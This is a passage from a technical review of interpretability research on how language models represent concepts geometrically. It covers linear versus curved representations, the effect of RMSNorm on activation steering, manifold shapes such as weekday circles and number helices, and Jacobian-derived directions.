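Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, steer a model by linearising each layer around one average activation. This works well only if the layer's Jacobians at other activations are similar, which is a stronger condition than pointwise linearity. They report that Jacobians of the same layer are strongly correlated across activations. Part of this correlation comes from the architecture, because each layer adds its output to the running vector, so its Jacobian always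 contains the identity matrix, whatever the weights. Only the rest of the Jacobian reflects what the model has learned.

A concept may also fall in between, needing several directions but far fewer than one per input. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* gives the example of a temperature manifold, where one sparse-autoencoder feature responds to cold weather at one end and another responds to extreme heat at the other. Each feature may correctly describe its end of the manifold, but neither describes how the model represents temperature as a whole.

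Directions can also move during training. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) concludes that linear structure in trained networks is "real but local", meaning that it shifts during training and depends on the scale of analysis. The clearest evidence comes from a synthetic transformer with about 500,000 parameters and from small add-on modules for larger models, so it is unclear how far this extends to large models trained in full.

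### Fixing the coordinates in advance

Researchers could defend even the claim of a shared direction if they changed the coordinates. On the weekday circle, replace the two coordinates in the plane with a radius and an angle. The arc from Monday to Sunday becomes a straight line, and "one day later" becomes the same step of 51.4° every time. A similar change of coordinates can straighten a small enough patch of any smooth manifold. If researchers may choose nonlinear coordinates after seeing the data, curvature can never be evidence against a shared direction.

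*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of freedom can make a test trivial to pass. The test is meant to establish whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers transform the activations with an invertible map, usually a linear one, swap some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm matches every network that solves the task.

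Their experiments go further than the theorem. Language models had to predict who receives an object in a sentence about two people. With nonlinear maps, models with random weights matched the algorithm 100% of the time, even though they could not do the task. Only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match when the maps were linear. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore allowed the test to distinguish a trained model from a random one.

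Forbidding nonlinear maps still leaves open which other changes of coordinates to allow. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations should specify under which changes of coordinates it still holds. They distinguish three nested groups of changes. An affine change multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix and adds a constant vector. A similarity preserves angles but may rescale all distances by the same factor. An isometry preserves both angles and distances.

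The claims about the weekday circle fall into different groups:

- Whether a curve is straight, or two tangents are parallel, survives any affine change.
- The cosine of 0.62 between the tangents at Monday and Tuesday survives only similarities. Stretching the plane by a factor of three along Monday's tangent raises it to 0.92.
- A radius of 10, or a steering step of length 8, survives only isometries.

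A large enough stretch would bring the cosine between these two tangents arbitrarily close to 1, so a high cosine is evidence for a shared direction only if the researchers fixed their measure of angle beforehand. Yao and colleagues rate a claim as stronger if it holds under a larger group of coordinate changes. This works for comparing versions of the same claim, but ranking the four claims this way would be misleading, because pointwise linearity holds under every smooth, invertible change of coordinates only because it is such a weak claim.

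The architecture also limits the choice. An attention layer compares tokens through dot products between query and key vectors. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix, and all the keys by its inverse transpose, leaves every dot product the same, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the angles between its keys may be completely different. Yao and colleagues conclude that such angles are not properties of the function the model computes. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out comparing angles there. Mackey and colleagues use a tangent-space test that depends on both the origin and the measure of length. They give as a reason for using the ordinary origin and measure of length in the residual stream that layers add their outputs to it and RMSNorm rescales activations relative to zero.

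### What a claim has to name

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation can be false only if it names a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. They define a feature as linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over inputs x of ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, y(x) is the feature's true value, ℓ measures the error and ε is the tolerance.

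The choice of feature can determine whether a linear readout passes. On the weekday circle, a linear readout can identify the day perfectly by scoring each activation against the seven directions from the centre and taking the highest score. If the feature is instead the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear readout has a root-mean-square error of about 1.2 days. So on the same seven activations, the readout of the day's identity passes with a tolerance of zero, while the readout of its number fails with any strict tolerance. The circle also has no shared direction for "one day later", even though a linear readout can identify every day perfectly.

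The definition uses a single W and b for all inputs, so a local version has to restrict the inputs to a neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is too small, the hypothesis becomes trivially true again. For a single input x, W = 0 and b = y(x) give no error. A linear readout can fit any labels exactly on up to d + 1 activations in general position, which is 4,097 activations when d = 4,096. A good local fit is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only if the neighbourhood contains many more than d + 1 examples, or if the readout also works on nearby examples that were not used to fit it.

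Lee and colleagues' distinction between forming a representation and using it also applies to local claims. A good local readout is evidence only that the model forms the representation. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and observe the corresponding change in the output. The range of step sizes over which the output changes proportionally depends on the downstream map. Researchers who claim local linearity therefore need to specify whether they mean the representation's formation or its use, along with the step size and tolerance.

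## How normalization places activations on a sphere

Most transformers rescale the residual stream activation to a standard length before each attention or perceptron layer, which puts it on a sphere. The rescaling turns a straight step along a concept direction into an arc, so the architecture adds some curvature to the downstream map even if the concept is perfectly linear.

### The sphere and the ellipsoid

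Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm for this, as Vu and Nguyen note in *Angular Steering* (2025). RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain:

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = ‖h‖/√d

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h/RMS(h) = g ⊙ √d ĥ

Here ĥ is h divided by its length, g holds the d gains, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Normalization first rescales h to length √d, which is 64 when d = 4,096, without changing its direction. This places h on a sphere. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid whose semi-axes have lengths √d·|gᵢ|, as Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) show in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*. The ellipsoid is a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. This is usually true at the start of training, because gains usually start at 1, but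 generally not afterwards.

LayerNorm, the older version, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) points out that this removes the component of h along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm then rescales the result to length √d, which places it on a sphere with one dimension fewer, perpendicular to the all-ones vector. Finally, it applies the gains and a learned shift.

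To measure how much LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes, one study passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models. In six of them, the average angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector was between 88.7° and 90.0°, so there was almost nothing to remove. LayerNorm and RMSNorm therefore do nearly the same thing to these models' natural activations. The six include two Llama models, which use RMSNorm and never subtract the mean. Their result isn't surprising, because most vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The exception was GPT-2 XL at 101.5°, where the component along the all-ones vector is about a fifth of the activation's length.

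The gains have a larger effect. Without them, normalized activations in Llama-3-8B would have length 64, but their measured average length was 29.5 before attention layers and 21.3 before perceptron layers. The gains also turned activations by an average of 19.6° before attention layers, and they account for all of this turn because dividing by the root mean square doesn't change a vector's direction. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined the gains of 16 open models and found that in most of them the gains change systematically with depth, which implies a different ellipsoid at each layer.

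The ellipsoid, however, depends partly on how the weights are written. The next operation multiplies the normalized activation by a weight matrix, so folding the gains into that matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The sphere is harder to remove. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) concludes that, because of RMSNorm, the only linear changes of coordinates in the residual stream that the other weights could compensate for are rotations and uniform rescalings, both of which preserve angles. This supports Mackey and colleagues' decision to use the ordinary measure of length in the residual stream, where angles are more meaningful than they are between attention keys.

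### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Leave out the gains and write N(h) = √d h/‖h‖. A small change δ alters the length of h by ĥ·δ, because to first order only the part of δ along h makes h longer or shorter. The quotient rule then gives the change in h/‖h‖:

δ/‖h‖ − h(ĥ·δ)/‖h‖² = (1/‖h‖)(δ − ĥ(ĥ·δ))

Multiplying by √d gives the Jacobian:

J(h) = (√d/‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) and *Chaos in reason* (2026) give the same formula. The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the part of δ along h and keeps the rest, so a change in length alone doesn't affect the next layer's input. This is true for changes of any size, since N(th) = N(h) for every positive t. Because of the factor √d/‖h‖, the same small perpendicular change has half the effect when h is twice as long.

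Real models add a small constant ε to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. Under the exact Jacobian in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), a change in an activation's length affects the output dε/(‖h‖² + dε) times as much as a perpendicular change of the same size. This ratio is about 0.03% for ε = 10⁻⁵, d = 4,096 and an activation of length 12.

Gradients pass back through the same Jacobian during training, so they also shrink at long activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) says that length has little effect on the forward pass but matters in the backward pass. A small derivative at a long activation is therefore weak evidence that the output doesn't depend on a concept, because the length alone would make the derivative small.

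### From steering coefficient to angle

As with tangent steps on the weekday circle, adding a vector of length α perpendicular to an activation h turns it by

arctan(α/‖h‖)

Adding a perpendicular vector of length α to an activation of length 100 turns the activation by 11° at α = 20, 45° at α = 100 and 76° at α = 400. The Jacobian predicts a change in the normalized activation that is proportional to α. The error in this prediction, as a share of the predicted change, is 10% at α = 20, 41% at α = 100 and 78% at α = 400. With a tolerance of 10%, normalization is therefore linear for perpendicular steps of up to about a fifth of the activation's length. Later layers may stop being approximately linear at smaller steps.

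The same coefficient can mean very different steps in different models. The lengths below are the averages over all layers that Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli measured, and the turns follow from the arctan formula:

| Model | Average activation length | Turn from a perpendicular push of 20 | Turn from a perpendicular push of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 812 | 1.4° | 7.0° |
| GPT-2 XL | 237 | 4.8° | 22.9° |
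| Pythia-6.9B | 216 | 5.3° | 24.8° |
| GPT-J 6B | 111 | 10.2° | 42.0° |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78 | 14.4° | 52.1° |
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 24.3° | 66.1° |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 58.8° | 83.1° |

A push of 20 is a small adjustment in GPT-Neo and a drastic one in Llama-3-8B.

Most steering vectors are not exactly perpendicular to the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derive the coefficient that changes the cosine between an activation and a concept direction of length one from c to c′:

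α = ‖h‖ (c′√(1 − c²)/√(1 − c′²) − c)

Suppose two activations both have length 100, and their cosines with the concept direction are 0.3 and −0.3. To reach a cosine of 0.7, the first needs a coefficient of 64 and the second needs 124. Using the same coefficient for every token therefore turns their activations by different amounts, even if the activations are equally long.

### The residual stream does not lie on the sphere

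It is easy to slide from "each layer reads a point on a sphere" to "activations live on a sphere". *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), for example, describes normalization as "explicitly constraining residual-stream norm". For most current models this is wrong. They use an arrangement called pre-norm:

new h = h + f(Norm(h))

Under pre-norm, the layer f receives a normalized copy of h, while h itself keeps its original length. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the sum h + f(h) and so resets the length of the residual stream at every layer. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) states that the length of the residual stream is bounded under post-norm but not under pre-norm.

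In practice, the length of the residual stream grows with depth. Everett explains that in networks with random weights, each layer adds a vector of roughly fixed length, nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, so by Pythagoras the length grows with the square root of the number of layers. Length also grows in trained models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports increases by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. Over the five layers examined in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the factor was 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in a Pythia model and 8.8 in a Llama model. A coefficient that suits an early layer may therefore have little effect at a late one.

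Within a single layer, the sphere can still be a fair approximation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* finds that activations cluster in a thin shell in seven models. But how closely their lengths agree depends on the model and on which tokens are included. Aparin and Gaintseva measured activations three quarters of the way through seven models. For the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of the activation length was 6–9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma-2-9B. When they included every token in the prompt, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 8% to 140%, mainly because the activations of the first few tokens have very different lengths from the rest.

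Some experimental designs do keep the residual stream on a sphere. GeoNorm, for example, removes the part of each layer's output that lies along h and uses the remainder to turn h without changing its length. With GeoNorm's step size set to 1, a remainder of length α turns h by α/‖h‖ radians. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant that adds the remainder to h and then rescales the result to h's old length, which gives the arctan rule again. A remainder as long as h turns h by 57° in GeoNorm and by 45° in the variant.

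### Why length still matters

Vu and Nguyen argue from the geometry of RMSNorm that direction, not magnitude, is "the core representational unit". This is well supported as a claim about where models store concepts. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for the sentiment of short film reviews reached 92.5% accuracy on ordinary activations, 92.4% on activations scaled to length one and 53.4% on length alone. Results were similar for truthfulness and toxicity, and in the other models they tested. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* likewise reports that probes for grammatical structure did about equally well with and without normalization.

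But an activation's length still affects later layers. Suppose a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 20 to an activation of length 100, turning it by 11.3°. If the activation were twice as long, the layer would receive the same normalized input and add the same vector, but the activation would turn by only 5.7°. The next layer would therefore receive an input pointing in a different direction.

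Growth in the residual stream also makes it harder for later layers to change its direction. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the length of each layer's addition with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Training could offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás et al. note that most training methods penalize large weights.

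In a steering experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations until their cosine with a concept direction was 0.7, then varied only their length. Making the activations 20% longer than the originals reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the steered concept. Later layers normalize their inputs, so length can have made this difference only by changing how far those layers' additions turned the activation. It is less clear why this helps, but Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept.

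### Architectural and conceptual curvature

If researchers record the residual stream after normalization, as Vu and Nguyen do, the activation manifold itself lies on the sphere or ellipsoid, whereas if they record it before, the sphere is part of the downstream map. In both cases this curvature is the same for all concepts, and an untrained model has it too.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that a model's token scores lie on a single ellipsoid for every possible input, because the model normalizes its activations before the final matrix converts them into scores. Scores for weekdays and for random strings lie on the same ellipsoid, so curvature that comes from normalization can reveal little about meaning.

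When a concept varies along a straight line h₀ + sv in the residual stream, normalization turns that line into a curve. If we ignore the gains, the curve is part of a great circle, the straightest kind of path on a sphere. A curve in normalized activations can therefore refute the linear representation hypothesis only if it bends away from a great circle.

Normalization corrects a tangent step's outward error when the weekday circle is centred at the origin, as in the earlier examples. Suppose instead that the circle still has radius 10, but its centre is 99.5 from the origin in a direction perpendicular to its plane. Every weekday activation then has length 100. A tangent step of 8.98 from Monday ends 3.44 from the circle, but only 0.40 outside the sphere of radius 100. Rescaling the result to length 100 returns it to the sphere but leaves it 3.41 from the circle.

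Curvature on a sphere splits in the same way. For a curve with radius of curvature R on a sphere of radius ρ,

1/R² = 1/ρ² + k²

where k measures how sharply the curve bends away from a great circle. With R = 10 and ρ = 100, the sphere contributes 0.0001 of the total 0.01, or 1%. The other 99% belongs to the weekdays.

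## Curved shapes observed in language models

Normalization curves the representations of all concepts in the same way. To find curvature specific to one concept, researchers record activations while a model processes text and examine how the activations are arranged. These recordings are evidence only about the activation manifold.

### Circles, a helix and a winding curve

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in 2024 without searching for weekdays. They took the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, grouped those with high cosine similarity, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then plotted each group's principal components, the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most. Weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century lay in order around loops in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, as did weekdays and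 months in Mistral 7B. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active. This strength set the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

Even the cone is a simplification. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* replots the vectors for weekdays and months from layer 8 of Mistral 7B in three dimensions, with each vector scaled to length one. The loops rise and fall along the third dimension, which a flat plot hides.

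Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, recorded GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. A Fourier transform, which picks out repeating patterns, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They combined the two patterns in a generalised helix:

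h(a) = a·c + Σ [cos(2πa/T)·p_T + sin(2πa/T)·q_T], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here a is the number, and c, p_T and q_T are fixed vectors fitted by regression. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B also had helical representations of numbers.

The formula implies that the direction of adding ten is more stable between neighbouring numbers than the direction of adding one. Adding one turns the four circles by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6°, so its direction changes sharply from each number to the next. Adding ten returns the first three circles to where they started. Only the straight part and the slowest circle change, so the direction varies gradually.

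The third case comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 residual stream for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages formed a single winding curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance.

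### Why a continuous feature becomes a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds* (Modell et al.) describes a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999, and represents each value by a vector of length one. The first of its two assumptions is that values and vectors correspond one to one and continuously. The vectors then have the same connectivity as the values, so an interval becomes a curve and a cycle becomes a loop.

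The second assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance d between the values:

cos(u, v) = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

For vectors of length one, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). When d is small, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², and substituting this gives

‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

Every short step along the curve is therefore the same multiple of the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up these steps gives their theorem that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to its length in the concept. Cosine similarities between close neighbours are enough to recover distances along the whole curve, even though similarities between distant points may not follow the same rule.

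Distance along a curve of activations can be estimated by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, route length and calendar distance had a correlation of 0.97. For years in GPT-2 small, the number of years between two dates fitted route length badly, because recent years were too far apart in the model's activations. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year) raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the gap between 1990 and 1999 is nearly five times the gap between 1900 and 1909.

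The result for years is weaker evidence than 0.99 suggests, because the scale was changed after the simplest one had failed. A one-dimensional curve can always be fitted perfectly by using each point's distance along the curve as the scale. The result still counts in favour of the theory because such a short formula was enough.

The theorem also concerns only length. Vectors of length one can't lie on a straight line, but an arc of a great circle would satisfy both assumptions. To explain why the observed curves bend more than such an arc, Modell and colleagues point out that later layers use activations largely through weighted sums. A weighted sum can't produce z² if a value z appears only as one coordinate, but it can compute any cubic function of z if the coordinates include z, z² and z³. Each extra power needs another dimension, and the curve has to bend into it.

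Gurnee and colleagues also explain the curvature by the need for resolution. A model that placed 150 character counts along a ray would need either very long activations or very small gaps between counts. Normalization makes this worse because it removes differences in length. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations have similar lengths. In a simulation, they confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve much like the one in the model.

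The training text may also contribute. Goodfire attributes the weekday circle to "Monday" occurring alongside "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than alongside other days. These explanations are compatible, but only the last two, resolution and word statistics, can explain why a model would curve a concept that later layers read in a single way.

### Estimates of dimension and curvature

A one-dimensional curve can occupy many dimensions, so "dimension" has two meanings here. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold. The linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to contain the manifold. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of two.

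Some 2026 estimates of intrinsic dimension cover all activations at once. Mabrok found an intrinsic dimension of 1–3% of the full space in six language models, which would be about 8 to 23 in a residual stream with 768 coordinates. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports about 20 to 25 for the paths that activations follow during reasoning, whatever the subject or model size. These figures combine every concept that varies in the text, so they are weak evidence about the shape of any one concept.

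A large gap between the linear and intrinsic dimensions can be a sign of curvature. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares the two for attention heads in vision transformers, which process images. The estimates were similar in early layers, but in later layers the linear dimension kept rising while the intrinsic dimension peaked and then fell.

Straight features can also produce this gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of dimensions the activations span. Suppose a model has 1,000 features in perpendicular directions and only one is active at a time. Each activation lies on one of 1,000 rays, so the intrinsic dimension is one almost everywhere, yet the rays together span 1,000 dimensions. Every feature in this model satisfies the linear representation hypothesis.

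Estimates for single concepts avoid this problem. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged the activations for each value of several ordered concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, then counted the components needed for 90% of the variance:

| Concept | Components for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column in a table | 1 |
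| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 |

They describe the first two rows as a replication of Gurnee and colleagues' curve, which is doubtful. Averages with over 90% of their variance along one axis are close to a straight line, whereas the character counts needed six components. The bracket averages in Gemma-2-2B may not even form a proper line. Depth 0 has its own direction and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so a single component could mostly separate "no nesting" from "some nesting". Bassi and Tomar also warn that averages can look orderly when the individual activations behind them are widely scattered.

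Two curves can span the same six dimensions but have different radii of curvature, so these component counts don't determine how long a steering step can safely be.

### Reading a curve with a linear probe

Gurnee and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear probe for the character count after layer 1. It explained 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). They warn that this does not show that the model stores the count along a line.

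A linear probe uses only the curve's projection onto the probe's direction. It works well if that projection steadily increases or decreases as the concept's value rises. For a helix whose axis is perpendicular to its circles, projecting onto the axis exactly recovers the number the helix represents, however tightly it winds.

A linear readout can fit well even when no part of the curve is straight. If values are spread evenly along an arc of a circle, the best linear readout has an R² of 0.999 for a quarter circle and 0.986 for a half circle, but only 0.61 for a full circle, where the projection onto a line has to turn back. An R² of 0.985 is therefore what one would expect from a curve whose tangent turns by 180° from one end to the other.

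The probe that reads values along the half circle points along its diameter. This direction is parallel to the tangent in the middle of the arc and perpendicular to the tangent at both ends. A step in the probe direction from either end therefore leaves the curve at a right angle, even though the probe reads values there quite accurately.

### Two tasks, two uses of the shape

Whether a model needs the curvature depends on the operation. In the line-breaking task, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to detect when the current line is almost as long as the earlier ones. An attention head does this by comparing the number of characters so far in the current line, i, with the width of a previous line, k. If each count were represented by a single number along a straight line, the head's score, a dot product, would be proportional to i × k and would keep rising with k, so it wouldn't peak at any particular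 width. If the counts are represented as angles on a circle, the score can be proportional to cos(θᵢ − θₖ + φ), which peaks when the counts differ by an amount set by φ.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. In the residual stream, the directions for the current count and the line width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key weights transformed them, the similarity was close to 1 where the line width slightly exceeded the current count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Several heads with different offsets together gave a precise estimate of the space left.

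They then replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace at the end of a 42-character line with the average for another character count. This changed the model's prediction about the line break, which shows that the subspace matters. The experiment does not separate the effect of the curve's bends from that of its straighter parts. The main evidence on that question is how the attention heads rotate the curve.

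In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations at the first number lay on a curve in layer 13, so they searched for a single direction u that controlled the answer. To test it, they ran the model on two prompts and copied only the coordinate along u from one to the other. When they copied the coordinate for 99 into the prompt about 12 and 61, the model answered 12. The swap made the model treat the first number as the larger one, but did not change that number to 99. On new two-digit examples, the swap produced the predicted answer 94% of the time.

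A head in layer 14 then copies the first number's size to the position of the second. The two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so their sum is a point in a plane, where a straight line separates "first is larger" from "second is larger". Twelve neurons perform much of the comparison. Six respond mainly within limited ranges of numbers, and six in the next layer combine their outputs.

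The representation is only partly linear. Position along u follows the logarithm of the number more closely than the number itself, so a step of the same size covers more numbers at 80 than at 20. The neurons that take input from the plane are also nonlinear, so their output need not change in proportion to a step along u, even though the same direction works across the whole range.

The two results concern different models, concepts and operations, and they don't conflict. The last stage of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the comparison in Qwen. The model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. This kind of comparison needs only a direction for each quantity, while finding a match at a set distance uses the curve.

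Hindupur and colleagues found u in Qwen by optimising for its effect on the answer, a method that can discover shortcuts the model doesn't normally use. They show that u is sufficient to change the answer but don't claim that it is necessary. Different models may also use different methods. Bassi and Tomar found that attention heads rearranged the averages for indentation far more in Qwen3-4B than in either Gemma model, though probes read indentation equally well in all three.

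A much smaller network shows both uses of one curve side by side. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number seen so far. Its number vectors formed a curve, with 70% of the variance along one direction. They gave one number in a sequence part of the vector of a larger number:

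- Copying only the part along the main direction made the model keep choosing the original number after a bigger one had appeared, in 40% of the relevant cases. It changed which number the model named less than 1% of the time.
- Copying everything else made the model name the new number in 92% of cases, and affected the choice of maximum in under 3%.

The straight part therefore represents order and the curved remainder represents identity, although the separation is imperfect for numbers close together. A straight line that misses the origin would also allow both operations, so the curve was not strictly required. The model has no normalization, so vector length can encode order more easily than in a real transformer.

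### What a plot cannot establish

In the same small model, a linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction that controlled comparisons. Recorded activations alone can't show which part of the arrangement later layers use, or whether the points between recorded values mean anything.

GPT-2 small represents the days of the week in a clear circle, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation. Later layers evidently use the circle to determine which day the question mentions.

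A circle of days in the activations does not show that the model adds days by rotating around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from "6+8=" into questions about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying activations from the August question into a plain sum made the model answer 14 or, strangely, 114. The circle of answer months became visible only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. The model does compute with curved representations, since its representation of the sum has circular components with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but these components represent numbers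 and would not appear in a plot of the months.

Positions between days on the circle are just as easy to misinterpret. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activation about as far. When they asked the model to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

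## Directions computed from Jacobians

Plots of recorded activations don't show which parts of a shape the later layers use. For small changes, the Jacobian J(h) of those layers at an activation h can show this. If w picks out one quantity in the model's output, such as the score of a token, a small step δ from h changes that quantity by about w·J(h)δ. Among small steps of the same length, a step along J(h)ᵀw therefore raises it most. Researchers can compute this direction from a single prompt, without contrasting examples. It is evidence only about how the later layers map activations to outputs, because J(h)ᵀw may point partly or wholly off the activation manifold.

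### One average Jacobian per relation

In 2024 Evan Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobians to study how language models recall facts such as the capitals of countries. For a prompt like "The capital of France is", let s be the activation at "France" in a middle layer, and let F(s) be the final activation, from which the model predicts "Paris". The tangent approximation around one country sᵢ is

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + J(sᵢ)(s − sᵢ)

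Averaging this over a handful of countries gives a single map for the whole relation, which they called a linear relational embedding:

F(s) ≈ Ws + b

Here W is the average of the Jacobians J(sᵢ), and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − J(sᵢ)sᵢ.

They then applied the map to new subjects and checked whether it gave the model's answer. For example, the map for "plays the instrument" turned "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". This is a much harder test than pointwise linearity, because the step from one subject to another is not small and the same W has to work for all of them. The map worked for some relations, but for many others the model gave correct answers that the map didn't reproduce. Hernandez and colleagues also had to multiply W by a constant greater than one, because the average Jacobian underestimated how much the output changed between subjects.

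### An exact matrix for one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, looked for a matrix that gives the model's output F(x) exactly when multiplied by the input x. The ordinary Jacobian J(x) generally doesn't do this. In the extreme case of RMSNorm, J(x)x is zero.

Golden's solution relies on the fact that the nonlinear steps in models such as Llama 3 are products, in which one factor is linear in the input and the other isn't. RMSNorm multiplies its input by one over the root mean square. An attention layer multiplies value vectors, which are linear in its input, by attention weights, which are not. A gated perceptron layer multiplies a linear function of its input by a nonlinear gate. Golden runs the model once, treats the nonlinear factors as constants with the values they had in that run, and differentiates what is left. The result is the detached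 Jacobian, with one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token's vector xᵢ:

F(x) = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + …

In six model families, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, this sum reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at standard numerical precision.

The matrices can help explain a single prediction. After "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output directions that the matrices most amplify correspond to possible next words such as "most" and "one", and the matching input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin".

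Exact reconstruction at one input does not predict the output at nearby inputs, because the frozen factors change with the input. For example, the activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) has a sigmoid factor of 0.881 at x = 2. Freezing that factor gives the line 0.881x, which matches the correct output of 1.76 at x = 2 but has the wrong slope, since the derivative of Swish there is 1.091. When x rises from 2 to 3, the output rises by 1.096, compared with 1.091 along the tangent and 0.881 along the frozen line.

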